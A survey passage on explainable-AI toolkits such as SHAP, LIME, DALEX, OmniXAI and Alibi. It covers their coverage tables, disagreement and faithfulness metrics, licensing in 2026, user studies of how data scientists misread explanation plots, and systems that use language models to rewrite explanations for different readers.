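Przemysław Biecek introduced DALEX for R in 2018, and it also has a Python version. The developer wraps the model and some data in a single object, and every explanation method works through that wrapper, whatever software trained the model. Darias and colleagues list LIME, SHAP and accumulated local effects (ALE) among DALEX's methods, along with measures of accuracy and fairness. An ALE plot, like a partial dependence plot, shows how the model responds to a feature across a population, but it changes each person's value only slightly, so it creates fewer impossible inputs when features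 are correlated.

DALEX also offers break-down, which divides up a score as SHAP does but changes the features in one order instead of averaging over every order. If the low-income, average-debt borrower is the reference and income changes first, the applicant gets +0.20 for income and −0.25 for debt. If debt changes first, the applicant gets +0.05 for income and −0.10 for debt. Both pairs add up to −0.05.

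OmniXAI comes from Salesforce and covers more types of data. According to Salesforce's *Welcome to OmniXAI’s documentation!*, a developer supplies the following:

- the model
- a function that converts raw data into the model's inputs
- if necessary, a function that converts the model's outputs into probabilities
- a list of methods by name, such as `["lime", "shap", "mace", "pdp", "ale"]`, where MACE is a counterfactual search and PDP means partial dependence

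The `explain` command then returns all the local explanations, and `explain_global` returns the global ones. A dashboard shows the results together, lets people change an input to see what happens, and can show a second model beside the first. Settings for a particular method go in a separate argument. In Salesforce's example, which predicts income, the developer sets MACE to ignore sex, race, family relationship and capital losses, so no counterfactual changes them. To add a method, a developer writes one class and gives it a short name, which makes the method available through the same commands.

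This makes it easy to compare methods, but Salesforce's documentation says the interface "hides all the details behind the explainers". Those details include SHAP's reference input and LIME's kernel width, which can greatly change an explanation. If a developer only names the methods to run, each one uses its default settings.

### Coverage by explanation, data and access

| Toolkit | Feature attribution | Response curves | Counterfactual or contrastive | Example cases | Rules or readable models | Data | Model access |
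|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Yes | – | – | – | – | Tables, text, images | Queries |
| SHAP | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Tables, text, images | Queries or internals |
| InterpretML | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Tables | Queries, or trains its own model |
| AI Explainability 360 | Yes | Time series only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tables, text, images, time series | Queries or internals |
| DiCE | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Tables | Queries or gradients |
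| Alibi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tables, text, images | Queries or internals |
| Captum | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Tables, text, images | Mostly internals |
| DALEX | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Tables | Queries |
| OmniXAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Tables, text, images, time series | Queries or internals |

Every toolkit in the table offers feature attribution. DiCE can derive attribution scores from its counterfactuals by counting how often each feature changes. Only AI Explainability 360 and Alibi offer methods in every column. The tools for language-model internals don't fit these columns, since they record or change a model's internal activity and need its weights.

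A toolkit's methods don't all work with every type of data or model that it supports. Alibi has methods for text, for example, but its counterfactual methods don't work on text. According to its page on PyPI, the Python package index, the Contrastive Explanations Method and two of the counterfactual searches need only queries to the model, but they assume the model is differentiable, meaning that its score changes smoothly. The score from a set of decision trees changes in jumps, so these methods suit neural networks better than the tree models common in credit scoring. Alibi's reinforcement-learning method doesn't have this restriction.

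### Comparison tables by toolkit makers

Several published tables compare the toolkits, and they rank them very differently. Arya and colleagues counted categories of explanation in 2019. Darias and colleagues counted which of seven well-known methods each library had in 2021. Salesforce's table has 25 rows, each for one method applied to one type of data. The ticks add up as follows:

| Toolkit | Arya and colleagues, out of 6 | Darias and colleagues, out of 7 | Salesforce, out of 25 |
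|---|---|---|---|
| AI Explainability 360 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| InterpretML | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Alibi | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| DALEX | 2 | 4 | – |
| DiCE | – | 1 | – |
| Captum | – | – | 10 |
| OmniXAI | – | – | 25 |

In the 2019 table by its makers, AI Explainability 360 gets six ticks and Alibi gets one. In the independent table by Darias and colleagues, AI Explainability 360 is credited with three methods and Alibi with five. Most of the difference comes from what each table counts. The makers' table gives a toolkit one tick for each kind of explanation it offers, however many methods of that kind it includes, and Alibi's only tick was for local post-hoc explanation. Darias and colleagues counted methods but had no column for ProtoDash, the Boolean rule learner or TED, so they credited AI Explainability 360 with three methods when its makers counted ten.

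The makers of AI Explainability 360 and OmniXAI each compared toolkits using categories that their own toolkit fully covered. In Salesforce's OmniXAI table, seven rows have a tick for OmniXAI alone. Three of these are for "learning to explain", a method that trains a second model to pick out the important features. The table has no rows for anchors, prototypes, rule learners or Explainable Boosting Machines, which are specialities of rival toolkits. Some entries are also out of date. The table lists Alibi as lacking partial dependence plots, which it now has, and shows OmniXAI as the only toolkit for time series, although AI Explainability 360 added three time-series methods in 2023.

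Only two columns in these tables concern the person who receives the explanation. In 2019 Arya and colleagues included a column for "persona-specific" explanations and ticked it only for their own toolkit. In their 2020 table of 14 toolkits, they renamed it "self-explaining", which drops the claim about users. Darias and colleagues had a column for personalisation and marked all five libraries they reviewed "No", including AI Explainability 360. They wrote that DALEX's Arena dashboard allows "interactive exploration and personalization", but marked DALEX "No" for both in their table.

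The tables' totals are of little use, but a developer can still use the tables as lists of features to look for, as long as they check each feature in the toolkit's current documentation.

### Which questions the methods answer

Another way to judge coverage is to start with what people ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled the XAI Question Bank in *Questioning the AI*, after interviewing 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM. It groups the questions that users ask about an AI system. Liao was also on the team that made AI Explainability 360. Here are the groups, with an example of each for the loan applicant and the methods that help to answer it:

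| Kind of question | Example | Methods in the toolkits |
|---|---|---|
| How the model works overall | What does the bank look for? | Partial dependence, ALE, surrogate models, rule learners, Explainable Boosting Machines |
| Why this result | Why did I score 0.35? | LIME, SHAP, break-down, integrated gradients, prototypes |
| Why not another result, and how to get it | What would get me approved? | Counterfactuals, contrastive explanations |
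| What if | What if I got a raise? | ICE curves, what-if dashboards |
| What would keep the result the same | Would I be refused on any income? | Anchors, pertinent positives |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong about people like me? | Accuracy measures, Alibi's trust scores |
| Data | Whose records did the model learn from? | ProtoDash, OmniXAI's data analysis |
| Output | What does 0.35 mean, and what will the bank do with it? | None |
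| Other | Will the model change before I reapply? | None |

"Why this result" has the most methods, and nearly all of them return a score for each feature, although researchers have also developed alternatives. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) lists seven feature-importance methods for tabular data and 16 rule-based ones, and links to code for ten of the 16. The toolkits have adopted few of those rule-based methods.

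The toolkits offer little or nothing for the lower rows of the table. ProtoDash can summarise a dataset, but it can't show where the records came from or who is missing from them. Alibi's trust scores estimate how far to rely on a single prediction, which only partly answers questions about errors. No method covers the meaning of the output or future changes to the model, because those depend on the bank's policies, not the model. A software library can reasonably leave such questions to the bank, but an applicant has no reason to separate them from questions about the model, and a complete set of toolkit outputs would still leave them unanswered.

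### When attribution methods disagree

A developer who wants to know why the applicant scored 0.35 can run several methods and may get different answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) ran six attribution methods on the same predictions and found that the methods often disagreed, more so on text than on tabular data.

They measured agreement in six ways, four of which compare the $k$ features that each method ranks highest. Feature agreement is the share of those features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both explanations, sign agreement counts only those that move the prediction in the same direction, and signed rank agreement counts only those that meet both conditions. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features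 that the user chooses.

The SHAP values for the applicant are +0.125 for income and −0.175 for debt with the low-income reference, and −0.075 and −0.275 with the high-income reference. Debt has the larger absolute value in both, so feature and rank agreement for the top two features are perfect. Sign agreement is one half because income helps the applicant in one explanation and hurts in the other. An applicant would probably care more about whether income helped or hurt than about the ranking.

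The measures can also miss a disagreement. The two break-down explanations agree perfectly by all six measures because they have the same ranking and the same signs, but income gets +0.20 in one and +0.05 in the other.

Two explanations can disagree and both be correct, as the two sets of SHAP values are for their own references. Any measured rate of disagreement therefore includes both errors and differences in what the methods calculate. Before comparing two methods, a developer should give them the same reference and units. If they still disagree, interactions between features are a likely cause, as with the two orders in break-down.

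### The faithfulness correlation

A developer choosing between explanations that disagree needs a measure of how well each reflects the model. The best-known measure is the faithfulness correlation. In 2019, Arya and colleagues included a version of it in AI Explainability 360, which they thought was possibly the first toolkit to measure the quality of explanations.

It requires a base value for each feature, which stands for "no information". The software replaces one feature with its base value, records the model's probability for the original prediction, restores the feature and moves on to the next. If $\theta$ is the list of attributions, counted as support for the prediction, and $p$ is the list of recorded probabilities, then

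$$\phi = -\rho(\theta, p),$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Replacing an important feature should make the model less sure of its prediction, so a good explanation has a $\phi$ close to 1.

The applicant's score of 0.35 means a 0.65 probability of refusal. With the low-income, average-debt borrower as the base, replacing income raises that probability to 0.70 and replacing debt lowers it to 0.40. SHAP's support for refusal is −0.125 from income and +0.175 from debt. Replacing debt, the feature with more support, gives the lower probability, so $\phi$ is 1, a perfect score. With the high-income, light-debt borrower as both the base and SHAP's reference, $\phi$ is also 1, although income now counts against the applicant.

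With only two features, $\phi$ is always 1 or −1 as long as the two scores differ from each other and so do the two probabilities, so it shows only whether the explanation put the features in the right order. It is less crude with more features, but it still has several problems.

Correlation doesn't always reveal errors in the size or sign of attributions, because it stays the same if every attribution doubles or if the same amount is added to each. An explanation could show every feature counting against the applicant and still score as well as a correct one.

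The measure can miss joint effects. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either heavy debt or a recent default, and an applicant has both. Replacing only one leaves the refusal in place, so the probabilities don't change, and an explanation that correctly names both gets no credit.

Black is a common base value for images, but no level of debt obviously means "no information". As in SHAP, replacing one feature while the others stay the same can also produce an applicant who could not exist.

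A high $\phi$ also doesn't mean the explanation is useful to anyone. Arya and colleagues call their measures proxies and say that evaluation by people is usually the gold standard.

Writers and libraries don't even agree on what "faithfulness" means. Bodria and colleagues describe a version that removes features cumulatively, so the applicant's second probability would be 0.60 rather than 0.70. Seth, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *xai_evals*, a library from the AI company Arya.ai, use a different formula:

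$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|f(x)-f(x_i')|\cdot|a_i|.$$

Here $x_i'$ is the input after a change to feature $i$, and $a_i$ is that feature's attribution. For the applicant and the first reference, the score is (0.05 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.175) / 2 = 0.025. Doubling both attributions would double the score, so inflating the attributions can improve it. Reversing their signs would have no effect.

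The two libraries also define "monotonicity" differently. AI Explainability 360 adds supporting features from the least important to the most and checks whether the model's probability keeps rising. For the other library, Seth and colleagues give a formula that measures the share of neighbouring features whose attributions have the same sign. Reordering a dataset's columns could therefore change the result.

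### One metric in four implementations

Even with the same formula, two libraries can produce different results. In 2023 Le, Nauta and colleagues, in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, tested this with infidelity, the measure that appeared in the most toolkits they reviewed. It compares what an explanation implies about a change to the input with what the model does:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top\Phi - (f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

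$I$ is a random change to the input and $\Phi$ is the explanation. The best possible score is zero. Le and colleagues used three gradient-based methods to explain a network's prediction for one image of a handwritten digit. They scored those explanations with the metric's original code and with three libraries, all at their default settings.

| Implementation | Integrated gradients | GradientShap | Saliency | Saliency ÷ integrated gradients |
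|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |

The same explanation scores 1.21 in one implementation and 24,780 in another. Le and colleagues attribute such gaps to the libraries changing the input in different ways by default. All four implementations rank the methods in the same order, but the differences between the methods' scores vary in size. Saliency scores only slightly worse than GradientShap in Captum, but about 200 times worse in Quantus.

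The order can also change, as the loan table shows when the Shapley values are compared with the effects of changing one feature at a time. Those effects are +0.05 for income and −0.25 for debt, counting a move to low income or to average debt as one step.

| Changes to the input | Infidelity of Shapley values | Infidelity of one-at-a-time effects |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0.0056 | 0 |
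| Both features together | 0 | 0.0225 |

Each explanation is perfect for one kind of change and imperfect for the other, so the default determines which one ranks higher. The stable order in the experiment may therefore not hold elsewhere, especially since it comes from a single image. Le and colleagues advise against comparing scores from different libraries and ask researchers to report the metric's name and the library's version and settings.

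### Evaluation libraries

Le and colleagues found 17 toolkits with at least one measure of explanation quality. Twelve only evaluated explanations, and the other five, including Captum and AI Explainability 360, also produced them.

They recommended Quantus to most people who develop explanation methods. It works with PyTorch and TensorFlow and had the broadest set of measures. It can run the random-weights test that some gradient methods failed. It can also measure how many features an explanation uses and how much the explanation shifts when the input changes slightly. At the time, it didn't support text.

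OpenXAI concentrates on feature attributions for tabular data, including several credit datasets. It has a public leaderboard and 5,000 artificial cases with 20 features, built so that the correct explanation is known. It uses the agreement measures from the research on disagreement, but can compare an explanation with the known correct one instead of with another method's. This comparison provides much stronger evidence, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. Seth and colleagues object that results on artificial data may not carry over to real problems. Only five of the 17 toolkits had datasets that included known correct explanations.

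Two libraries from 2025 combine explanation and evaluation. Seth and colleagues' xai_evals covers tables and images, and the methods it evaluates include Backtrace, for which it has its own explainers. *ExplainBench* (Afful, 2025) puts SHAP, LIME and DiCE behind one interface, with three datasets often used in fairness research. It measures how well an explanation matches the model, how many features it involves and how stable it is. Applying one scale to such different outputs can mislead. For the applicant, DiCE would propose changing one feature and SHAP would score two, so DiCE would look simpler even though the two outputs answer different questions.

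The larger gap concerns people. Le and colleagues sorted 86 measures by 12 qualities that a good explanation should have. Five of the 12 had no measure in any toolkit:

- whether the explanation suits its users' needs
- how much users can control or interact with it
- its format and structure
- whether it gives probabilities
- how complicated the feature interactions in it are

Most measures assessed whether the explanation matches the model, is stable, or fits existing knowledge. Fifty-one measures worked on feature importance and 52 on heatmaps, which are feature scores for the pixels of an image, but only two worked on prototypes and two on rules or trees. A developer could run every measure in every library and still not know whether a loan officer or an applicant would find the explanation useful. Le and colleagues think some of the missing qualities, including fit with users' needs,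 are better assessed through studies with people than by automatic tests.

### Maintenance and licences in late 2026

SHAP is the best maintained of the toolkits. It had a release in October 2026, and its release notes list more than two dozen first-time contributors to version 0.52.0 alone. It has an MIT licence (Lundberg, 2026, *shap 0.51.0*), so companies can use it in commercial products for free. InterpretML has the same licence (Anaconda, *interpret*) and had several releases in early 2026. Captum is also still being developed, and its BSD licence is similarly permissive.

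LIME and OmniXAI use BSD licences too, DiCE uses MIT, and AI Explainability 360 uses Apache 2.0. DALEX uses the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes software built on it to share the source code on the same terms. That condition affects a company that sells scoring software built on DALEX, but not a bank that runs DALEX only on its own computers.

Alibi is the exception, because Seldon (2024) announced on 22 January that future versions would move from Apache 2.0 to the Business Source License. Testing and development remain free, but production use requires payment. Seldon said the old licence no longer reflected the value of its software, and that it wanted to reduce the risk of others profiting from its work. The copy of the new licence that Seldon publishes for another of its products includes the statement that the licence "is not an Open Source license".

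The licence change began with version 0.9.5, which, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of alibi*, otherwise consisted mostly of bug fixes and compatibility updates. Earlier versions are still under Apache 2.0, so a bank can use them in production for free if it can work with older dependencies. Under Seldon's *Licensing FAQs*, each version from 0.9.5 onward becomes Apache-licensed four years after its release, which is January 2028 for 0.9.5 and April 2028 for 0.9.6.

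Development seems to have stopped. An automated check that Ecosyste.ms recorded in August 2025 found no code changes and no activity on reported problems in the previous 90 days. In November 2026 PyPI still listed version 0.9.6, from April 2024, as the latest.

TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for running AI systems, has since bought Seldon, as SiliconANGLE's *TrueFoundry acquires MLOps pioneer Seldon AI to accelerate enterprise agentic AI* (2026) reported in June. Bajaj (2026), in *TrueFoundry + Seldon*, says the purchase covers "Seldon's business and customers" and promises that customers' existing models will keep running. Neither account mentions Alibi. A bank that wants to use version 0.9.6 in production should find out who can now sell it a licence and whether anyone will fix bugs.

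AI Explainability 360 has its own problems with old releases and installation, so the two toolkits with the widest range of explanations are among the riskiest to build on. A bank that wants attributions, counterfactuals and prototypes in 2026 may do better to use SHAP, DiCE and ProtoDash separately, even though its developers will have to connect them.

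## How data scientists read the outputs of InterpretML and SHAP

Data scientists should be the easiest people to explain a model to, since they know how models work and toolkit developers write mainly for them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well data scientists understand the plots from InterpretML's additive models and from SHAP.

### Six problems in an income dataset

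The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their daily work, and identified six common problems. They then prepared a test using US census data from 1994, in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They built four of the problems into the data and raised the other two through questions.

| Problem | How it appeared in the test | Noticed by |
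|---|---|---|
| Badly filled-in missing values | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Data that go out of date | Would this model work today, after adjusting for inflation? | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." listed as different kinds of work | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two features that both record education | 3 of 11 |
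| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases for debugging | How could you improve the model, given explanations of 20 of its mistakes? | 8 of 11 |

Eleven practitioners from a large technology company each got a notebook with the data, a trained model, a printed tutorial and one tool. Six used InterpretML and five used SHAP. Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average. The marking was generous, because any sign of confusion or suspicion counted, and the questions directed people to the relevant features. Even so, they caught the four problems in the data only 11 times out of 44. They still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

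The false ages created a spike in the model's predictions. Only high earners had their age changed to 38, so the data contained too many well-paid 38-year-olds, and the model learned that people of exactly that age earn more. An InterpretML user saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a statistical test on the data, and the result matched the plot. This user concluded, "All's good!" and gave the highest possible confidence rating. But the test used the same corrupted data as the model, so it could not have exposed the error.

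Both tools' plots accurately showed what the model had learned. The mistake was to treat that as a fact about people's incomes. The same thing could happen with the loan model. If the bank had filled in missing debts with the average, but only for borrowers who repaid, average debt would look safer than it is. The advice that the applicant reduce their debt to that level would then rest partly on a data error.

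### Why people trusted the plots

Several participants trusted the tools because they were popular and free for anyone to use. One said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another didn't fully grasp SHAP values but assumed there was a good reason for such a popular package to show them. Popularity is reasonable evidence that a library's code works, but not that the data in a particular project are sound.

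The plots themselves also inspired trust. The InterpretML user who accepted the spike had never seen a tool that visualized a model, and found it "very transparent". Kaur and colleagues argue that people took the plots at face value when they should have used them to look for problems.

Two participants, by contrast, made too little use of the tools. One, a SHAP user, noticed that different plots had different scales and asked whether reading a force plot required calipers. After failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores, this participant wanted to go back and check every answer. That response is more useful than "makes sense", but the participant came to doubt that SHAP offered much beyond what they could work out alone.

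### The survey of 197 practitioners

Kaur and colleagues next ran an online survey with the same data and models. After they removed gibberish and copied answers, 197 people remained, in four groups of about 50. Two groups saw InterpretML plots and two saw SHAP plots. Within each pair, one group saw the real output and the other saw a version in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

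Data scientists read InterpretML's plots more accurately than SHAP's. They also felt more confident that they understood InterpretML's plots and reported a lower mental load when using them. These differences held for both real and scrambled plots, which is unsurprising because someone can correctly identify the third-ranked feature on a plot even if its name is wrong.

Scrambling lowered people's confidence in the model, more so with InterpretML than with SHAP. But it made no significant difference to how reasonable they found the explanations, how often they voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Of all participants, 18.3% rated the model's readiness as low and 14.2% were neutral, so about two-thirds leaned towards using it. One person with scrambled SHAP plots gave an explanation that was plausible even without the plot, reasoning that an educated, married,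 white, full-time worker would have a high income, "which makes actual sense".

The survey also asked people what the score axis on each plot represented. For explanations of single predictions, 5.6% described it accurately, 16.4% got it partly right, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. For the other two kinds of plot, only 1.9% were accurate. People often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or for the correct answers in the data. In the loan table, debt's −0.175 is the amount that debt takes off the reference borrower's score, but someone making this mistake would read it as a score that the applicant received.

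In an exploratory analysis, people with more machine-learning experience tended to read the plots better and be less willing to deploy the model. There were exceptions. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw scrambled plots and found no "red flags".

The evidence for InterpretML's advantage over SHAP is weaker than the evidence of over-trust. InterpretML's plots came from an additive model and SHAP's from LightGBM, because calculating SHAP values for the additive model would have taken too long. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 90.7% and 90.4%, but InterpretML's advantage could have come from the model, the type of explanation or the design of the charts. Three of the researchers, Nori, Jenkins and Caruana, also helped to develop InterpretML. The researchers registered their main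 comparisons in advance, which made it harder to pick favourable results, and they published findings unfavourable to both tools. An independent replication would still be more convincing.

The setting was also artificial, because survey participants saw prepared outputs, could not run their own checks, and knew that nobody would suffer if they approved a bad model. They worked alone, too. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), based on interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, describes people in different roles interpreting a model's behaviour together, so a colleague might catch what one reader misses. Every participant had a tool, so the survey could not show whether people would have done better without one.

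### The same task without ready-made explanations

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added that comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They gave 119 practitioners the income data, again with the false ages and the redundant education features, and asked them five multiple-choice questions. One group had no ready-made explanations. Two groups had the standard plots from InterpretML or SHAP, and two had interactive dashboards (Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool) that let them filter data and test changes.

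| Group | Correct answers | Minutes spent | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| InterpretML plots | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP plots | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%. The groups with tools did barely better than that. When they were wrong, many had chosen the answer that the plot made most obvious. In one question, a tempting wrong answer was that the model must have predicted a low income because the starting value was strongly negative, but the positive contributions outweighed it.

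InterpretML's advantage over SHAP did not reappear. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort, although they were half the size of those in the 2020 survey and the questions required more reasoning.

The experiment is evidence that finished plots lead people to stop thinking too soon. Kaur and colleagues call this satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. People who were less confident in their answers also tended to be more accurate. The experiment does not establish that explanations make people worse at understanding models, because the group without ready-made explanations could build their own. They had hints with code for ranking the features and a link to a package that explains single predictions, and they read more documentation and wrote more code than the others.

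The dashboards were meant to encourage more careful thought but mostly added work. Participants complained of too many colours, switches and clicks, and some used the dashboards only to confirm what they already believed. An interactive tool can therefore have the same problem as a static plot if its users don't know what to ask.

### Predicting a model's behaviour from LIME and SHAP

A person who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do with a new case. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested this with 46 people with experience in data science or machine learning. Of these, 24 saw explanations from LIME and 22 from SHAP. The model classified Boston homes as low, medium or high in price. In a trial run, people had relied on what they knew about things like crime rates, so the researchers renamed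 the five features F1 to F5.

Participants studied three homes with explanations of the model's output, one from each price class, and then predicted the output for two new homes. The model had misclassified both, so participants could not predict its output just by knowing the right price. SHAP users made 15 correct predictions out of 44, which is about the third expected from guessing among three classes. LIME users made 20 out of 48, but the difference between the tools was not significant.

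The researchers then showed explanations of misclassified homes and counterfactual examples close to the model's decision boundary. Correct predictions rose to 23 out of 44 with SHAP and 31 out of 48 with LIME. This suggests that a developer should show examples from both sides of the boundary alongside an attribution. But some of the improvement may have come from practice, because participants were answering the same questions about the same two homes for a second time. No group repeated the task without the extra examples for comparison.

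In another part of the test, participants answered questions about how features affected the model's prediction for a home. SHAP users scored an average of 8.2 when the model was confident about the home and 5.6 when the home was near the decision boundary. LIME users' scores did not differ significantly between the two cases. Participants judged their own understanding poorly. Of the 20 participants the researchers asked, 15 thought the confident case was harder, but none of those 15 answered the questions about the borderline case correctly.

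Some of the confusion came from fixable problems with the charts. SHAP's plots changed scale from one home to the next, so a tiny contribution could have a long bar. LIME gave a range for each feature, such as F1 below 0.26 for one home and between 0.26 and 0.36 for another. People could not see why two homes in the same price class had different ranges. Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales and consistent explanations, which would be much easier to provide than a new attribution method.

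### Experts and novices with SHAP in 2026

Experience seemed to make people more careful in the 2020 survey, but careful users can still make mistakes. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to explore records of Titanic passengers. Novices built their whole analysis around the plots and treated them as the truth. Experts started from their own hypotheses, skimmed the plots and often wrote code to check a point another way. But several experts blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly told these sources apart.

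Novices answered 80.9% of the final questions correctly and experts 74.2%. With so few people and such varied scores, the difference could easily be due to chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to the novices' closer reading of the plots. Experts preferred dense plots and tables of counterfactuals, while novices preferred simple bar charts. The experts were all 30 or younger, so the results may not apply to people with decades of practice.

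The researchers first recruited 400 people with high scores on a test of AI knowledge, but had to abandon that round. In interviews, they found that most knew less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. Other online studies of practitioners now face the same risk.

### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Many recent studies ask people what they think of explanations without testing what they understood. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. Attributions from integrated gradients raised the clinicians' ratings of trust and understanding more than counterfactuals or anchors did. But the attribution charts contained more information, because they included every feature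 that appeared in the other two explanations. The model had also correctly flagged all five patients in the study as high-risk, so clinicians had no chance to reject a bad prediction.

Heart specialists in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP's bars and colours too, although several did not understand the axis labels or units until someone explained them. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses at a hospital that used SHAP to explain their work schedules looked at the explanations regularly. Nurses who used the explanations more tended to be more satisfied, but the study did not test whether they understood them correctly. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding text written by a language model to explanation plots raised 128 participants' ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5. Such ratings are weak evidence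 of actual understanding, because the practitioners who missed most of the problems in the income data had also rated their understanding highly.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) show that people can trust a model far more than its quality warrants. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Crowdworkers who saw a candidate's profile, the prediction and the model's origin, with or without accuracy figures, agreed with the model about 70% of the time. Those who saw all of this plus histograms and similar candidates agreed 83% of the time. Every added panel was accurate, but none revealed that the model used only race and gender. The participants were lay people and the display was specially designed, but a developer could assemble much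 the same display from toolkit outputs.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

Some results are more encouraging. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with an AI system's help. All three types of explanation reliably made their decisions more accurate than the AI's prediction alone. The task differs from auditing a model, because the reader can check an explanation against the text itself. The data scientists with the false ages could make a comparable check only by going back to the raw data.

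The form of the explanation also matters. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares giving people no explanation with giving them feature importance scores, single-point counterfactuals, or counterfactuals that cover a range of values. Only the range counterfactuals significantly improved both people's understanding of the model and the trust they showed in their decisions. The loan applicant, for example, would learn that any debt from light to average would bring approval. ReasonX already returns regions of this sort.

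An explanation can reflect the model accurately without helping its reader understand the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats accuracy and human understanding separately, and describes the evidence from earlier user studies as mixed. Some forms of explanation helped people predict a model's output, while others had no benefit or were linked to worse results. In *CoAX* (2026), simulated users understood a model better with attributions than without them, and SHAP and LIME performed similarly. That contradicts the 2024 experiment with practitioners, but simulated users may not get bored or settle for the first plausible answer.

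The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which combines 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People gained more from the AI's help in experiments where it gave an explanation. The analysis is exploratory, and those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. It also excludes the simple predictive models that practitioners usually explain with InterpretML and SHAP, so it cannot show whether the plots from these tools help data scientists.

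## Systems that rewrite toolkit outputs for different readers

If data scientists misread SHAP plots, a refused borrower is unlikely to be able to use one. A popular remedy is to have a large language model turn the toolkit's explanation into text for a particular reader. TED, in AI Explainability 360, also gives reasons in its audience's terms, but people must write those reasons in advance. A language model can cheaply write a new text for each case. In *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), each text cost about 0.4 cents, including grading.

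The prompt typically contains the prediction, the most important features with their values and scores, and instructions about the reader, so the language model doesn't have to work out why the bank's model refused someone. Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026) argue in *PONTE* that it couldn't do so reliably. They cite research in which language models were asked for the smallest change that would reverse a prediction and often suggested changes that were too large or didn't reverse it.

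A system like this can adapt three things to its reader:

- *Wording* is how the text expresses a fact, for example "debt −0.175" or "your debt lowered your score".
- *Content* is which of the toolkit's results the text includes, and in what order.
- *Computation* is what the toolkit calculates in the first place, including the method, the reference input and any limits on a counterfactual.

Better wording makes a result easier to read, but only new computation can answer a question that the toolkit's existing output doesn't cover.

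### One attribution for two readers

With a low-income, average-debt borrower as the reference, SHAP gives the applicant +0.125 for income and −0.175 for debt. A text for a developer could read:

> The score is 0.35, and the cut-off is 0.50. The reference case has low income, average debt and a score of 0.40. The Shapley values are +0.125 for income and −0.175 for debt, which add up to the −0.05 difference between the two scores. Each value averages a feature's effect over both orders of changing the features, so it does not predict the effect of changing one feature alone.

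A text for the applicant could read:

> We refused your application because it scored 0.35 and we approve scores of 0.50 or more. We compared you with someone who has a low income and average debt. Your income raised your score compared with theirs, but your heavy debt lowered it by more.

Both are faithful. The second changes the wording and drops some of the content, but keeps the reference, without which "raised" would mean nothing.

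Suppose the language model adds a friendly line: "Your income is fine, so you don't need to improve it." This is unfaithful because the +0.125 doesn't measure the effect of a raise. A raise could change the decision for someone who can pay off only part of the debt.

The sentence "Average debt would have got you the loan" is true of the bank's model, but the attribution doesn't contain that information. A language model that just cancelled the −0.175 would predict a score of 0.525, whereas the actual score would be 0.60. The system has to compute a counterfactual to include the sentence safely.

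### How PONTE adapts a text

PONTE starts with SHAP values and counterfactuals from DiCE. It describes the reader's preferences with four numbers between 0 and 1:

- *technicality*, from plain language to figures and specialist terms
- *verbosity*, from terse statements to flowing prose
- *depth*, from separate remarks about each feature to an account of how they interact
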